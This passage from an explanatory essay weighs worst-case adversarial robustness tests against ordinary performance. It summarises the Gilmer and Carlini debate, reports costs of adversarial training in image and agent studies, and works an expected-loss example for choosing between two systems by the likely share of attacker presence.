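Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that the allowed set is often arbitrary. Many papers on image classifiers limit an attacker to tiny changes in each pixel, and some justify this with the example of someone altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. A real attacker could knock the sign over, which is easier and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Defences against tiny changes often make the classifier worse on ordinary images, which Gilmer and colleagues argue should count as making it less secure.

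Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept that limits on pixel changes are a poor match for real threats. But they argue that a precise limit lets others check a claim, and that a system which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. This is a good defence of using the test to find weaknesses, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't make a pass reassuring.

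Worst-case errors are hard to find, and training against them can reduce ordinary performance. Finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In the CIFAR-10 test, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points. For the shopping agent, Wang, Li and colleagues found that training against harmful changes to the network gave lower average success than ordinary training, both without disturbance and under all five kinds of disturbance in their main comparison. Training with random noise that was weaker in the most sensitive channels gave higher success in all six cases. These results come from one small model and three training runs per method.

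Worst-case measures also cause false alarms. Pan and colleagues found that shrinking the safety budget or putting more weight on extreme outcomes blocked more dangerous steps but also rejected more harmless ones.

Goodfellow suggests weighing the two kinds of condition by how often they are likely to occur. In his view, it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Suppose that an attacker who can force the worst action is present on a share λ of visits, and that otherwise the agent makes only its ordinary mistakes. The expected losses are

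A: (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × 20

B: (1 − λ) × 0.1 + λ × 100

B becomes more dangerous than A when the share λ exceeds about 1.1%. A tester doesn't need to know λ precisely, because any value from 2% to 100% gives the same ranking.
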